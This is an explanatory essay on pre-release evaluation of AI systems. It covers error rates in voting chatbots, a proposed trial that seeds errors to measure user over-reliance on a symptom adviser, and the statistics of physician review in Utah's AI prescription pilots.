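How much evaluation a system needs before release depends partly on how many people would be affected by the same error. If 1,000 clerks each give one caller a wrong address, those are separate mistakes, but a chatbot that has learned an old address can misdirect everyone who asks for it. A shared error is also easier to correct, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once, but the developer has to find it first.

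The answers separate some common products quite clearly, but they don't add up to a score. A reversible error can still be serious if nobody notices it in time to reverse it, and a trivial error can cause a lot of harm in total if ten million people make it.

| | Image tool for personal use | Coding assistant with automatic tests | Chatbot answering voting questions | Symptom adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
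| **Undetected error** | Trivial | Usually minor, sometimes a security hole | A lost vote | Possibly death |
| **Can users check?** | Yes, by looking | Yes, where the tests reach | Yes, but many won't | Mostly not |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Yes | Usually | Not after election day | Often not |
| **Who bears the loss?** | The user | The company and its customers | The voter and the public | The patient |
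| **Shared errors** | Harmless | Possible | Very likely | Likely |
| **Thorough evaluation first?** | No | Not for low-stakes software | Yes, or send people to official sources | Yes |

Someone who makes a birthday card with an image tool can see that the dog has five legs and ask for another picture, so testing whether users notice such errors would waste money. The tool may still need other tests, because people can also use image generators to make fake nude pictures of someone they know. Those pictures harm the person shown, and the user's ability to check the output doesn't prevent that.

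A coding assistant is reasonable to release early if its users run automatic tests on everything it writes and can restore earlier versions. The developer should then worry most about what the tests don't cover, such as code that works but that people often misunderstand and use wrongly. Weidinger and colleagues give this example and suggest testing how readable the code is. Software that controls insulin pumps needs readability testing, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but a hobbyist's recipe website doesn't.

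### The voting chatbots

Chatbots can get voting questions wrong even when officials publish definite answers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

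Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

The test measured only the chatbots' answers, so we can't tell from it how many voters missed a deadline or went to the wrong place. Some would have checked, and some outdated answers may have been harmless. But misleading even a small share of voters could matter in a close local election, and those who learn of the mistake after election day can do nothing about it.

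In this case, the developer can make a large improvement without an elaborate trial. It can collect several hundred questions with official answers, ask the chatbot all of them every week before an election, and have it send people to the election office's website whenever its accuracy falls short. This mainly reduces *p*, the share of answers that are wrong, and when *p* is close to zero it hardly matters how many people check. The rest of the chatbot can stay available. Developers can hold back one function without delaying a whole product, though people debating whether to release a model tend to overlook this option.

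McQue also reports that chatbots recommended candidates. No list of official answers exists for that, so the same test wouldn't work.

### How to test whether users catch errors

A symptom adviser needs a human-user test. One could combine the comparison group from the trial by Bean and colleagues with seeded errors, like this:

1. The researchers recruit 800 adults who resemble the expected users, including people who read poorly or have little experience with AI.
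2. They write ten scenarios, and doctors agree in advance on the best action for each.
3. They randomly assign 400 people to use the adviser and 400 to use whatever they normally would at home.
4. For each person with the adviser, hidden instructions make it give dangerous advice in one randomly chosen scenario, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to rest. In the other nine it behaves normally.
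5. Afterwards, the researchers tell everyone which advice was wrong.

Each person sees only one seeded error because people who see many mistakes become suspicious. Errors would still be more common in the test than in normal use, so the test probably makes people look somewhat more careful than they are.

The main measure is the over-reliance rate, the share of seeded errors that people accept. It directly estimates 1 − *vd* in the formula for undetected errors. If the adviser gives dangerous advice in 2% of real conversations and people accept 30% of the seeded errors, they will accept dangerous advice in about 0.6% of real conversations. This holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the best seeded errors are copied from mistakes the adviser has made.

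The researchers should also measure how often people reject correct advice, and how often each group chooses the best action in the nine scenarios without a seeded error. The comparison group's answers to the tenth scenario show how many people would have made the same mistake without the adviser.

Before the trial starts, the developer has to decide what counts as passing. If it wants to be reasonably sure that people accept fewer than 20% of the seeded errors, no more than 66 of the 400 people can accept theirs. The adviser must also do at least as well as the alternatives, and users must not reject more than a set share of its correct advice.

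A *stopping rule* states when the researchers may end the trial early. They could check the results after the first 100 people with the adviser and stop if 35 or more have accepted the seeded error, because this would happen less than once in a thousand trials if the true rate were 20%. They shouldn't be able to stop early and declare a pass. If researchers check their results five times and stop as soon as these seem statistically significant, the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%.

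Such a trial isn't very expensive. Paying 800 participants $15 each for an hour would cost $12,000, although the doctors and researchers would cost more. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

A pass would justify only a limited release, because the participants' illnesses were invented and they knew they were in a study. Real patients may behave differently, but researchers can't deliberately give them dangerous advice to find out. The next stage therefore needs another way to find errors, usually a doctor who reviews the conversations.

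### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying this kind of staged release. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules so that a company can test a product. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance, and that severe acne is excluded.

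*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026), which relies on the company's description, instead reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and that the last stage uses a 10% monthly sample.

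Acne is a sensible place to start because a cream that doesn't work or irritates the skin does limited harm, the patient can see the result, and a doctor is available through the app. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, so the company has a financial reason to find errors that its patients might miss.

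Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations. Whether this counts as thorough evaluation depends on how the clinicians reviewed the recommendations, and the same is true of the pilot itself.

### What 500 clean reviews can show

If physicians review the first 100 prescriptions and find no errors, the AI may still make some. If it errs in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as an upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence. The bound is 3% after 100 cases without an error and 0.6% after 500.

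But this assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d* of the errors, the bound applies to *pd*, the rate of errors they would catch, so the bound on *p* is 3/(*dn*).

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 100 clean reviews | Upper bound after 500 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 10% | 2% |

If a physician reviewer catches 60% of errors, about 167 reviews that find no errors are as informative as 100 by a reviewer who catches every error. Two such physicians working independently would catch 84%, as in the face-recognition example, and the upper bound on the error rate after 100 cases with no errors found would fall from 5% to about 3.6%.

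Reviewers may also get worse during the pilot. By the 400th case they have probably seen a long run of good prescriptions, and research on rare errors suggests that this makes people more willing to conclude that nothing is wrong. In the second stage, the patient already has the prescription, so objecting means contacting the patient and changing a treatment. If *d* fell from 60% to 30%, 500 clean reviews would support a bound of only 2%.

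According to ABC News, the pilot can move to the next stage with 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions and every disagreement were a real error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 10%, compared with 3% if there were no errors. Many disagreements won't be errors, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams.

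A requirement for agreement is also easier to meet when reviewers are less careful. Suppose the AI is wrong in 8% of cases. Physicians who catch every error will report 92% agreement on average, and the AI will usually fail to reach 95%. If they catch only 60% of the errors, they will report about 95% agreement, and the AI has a good chance of moving to the next stage, where it gets less supervision. Reviewers' over-trust therefore lets errors through and also produces the evidence for loosening oversight.

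Observing no serious adverse events is reassuring only about common ones. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients.

### What Utah's other pilots add

An earlier pilot in Utah shows that reviewers don't approve everything. In January 2026, Doctronic's AI began processing renewals of existing prescriptions, with a physician reviewing each one. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported at the time that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's data. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over the first five months, physicians in the pilot agreed with only 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory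 results.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the difference suggests why staged release can be useful. The lower figure emerged while a physician was still approving every renewal, and the pilot was still in its first stage after five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the physicians worked for Doctronic. That gave them some reason to be lenient, but they still objected fairly often. The state has since begun an independent review.

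Some errors would be hard for any reviewer to find. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new medicine and the AI didn't ask, the case would look ordinary. Similarly, doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy, and if the questionnaire didn't reveal a pregnancy, two careful physicians could independently approve the same unsuitable prescription.

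Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That answer is reasonable if the physicians catch most errors, but agreement rates can't show that they do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in an undated update after about three months. It also stated that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so it was too early to know how much a delay would have harmed patients.

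The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter requirements for a later pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. Agreement must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. This fits the idea that worse errors call for more evidence, since a mistake with an antidepressant can do more harm than one with an acne cream. But a stricter requirement gives the company's reviewers a stronger reason to agree.

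The state could estimate *d* by planting errors in the form of invented patients with unsuitable prescriptions. No real patient would be at risk, because the prescriptions would never be filled. If *d* were 60%, the state would need about 830 clean reviews instead of 500 to support an upper bound of 0.6%.

Planted errors would be even more useful in the last stage, when physicians see only a sample. Suppose the AI issues 200 acne prescriptions a month, and an update raises its error rate to 5%. A 10% sample contains 20 prescriptions, of which one is wrong on average. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they have a 54% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first month and a 16% chance of finding nothing in three months. In those three months, about 30 patients would get the wrong prescription. The physicians also review every case with a reported side effect, which should expose some errors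 sooner, but not those where the cream just doesn't work.

Expanding the pilot would raise the same problem. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Five hundred clean reviews of adults with acne would be weak evidence about how the system would perform in either case. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it considerably without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's summary. The count of clean reviews should therefore restart whenever the patients, the drugs or the model change enough that the old cases no longer resemble the new ones.
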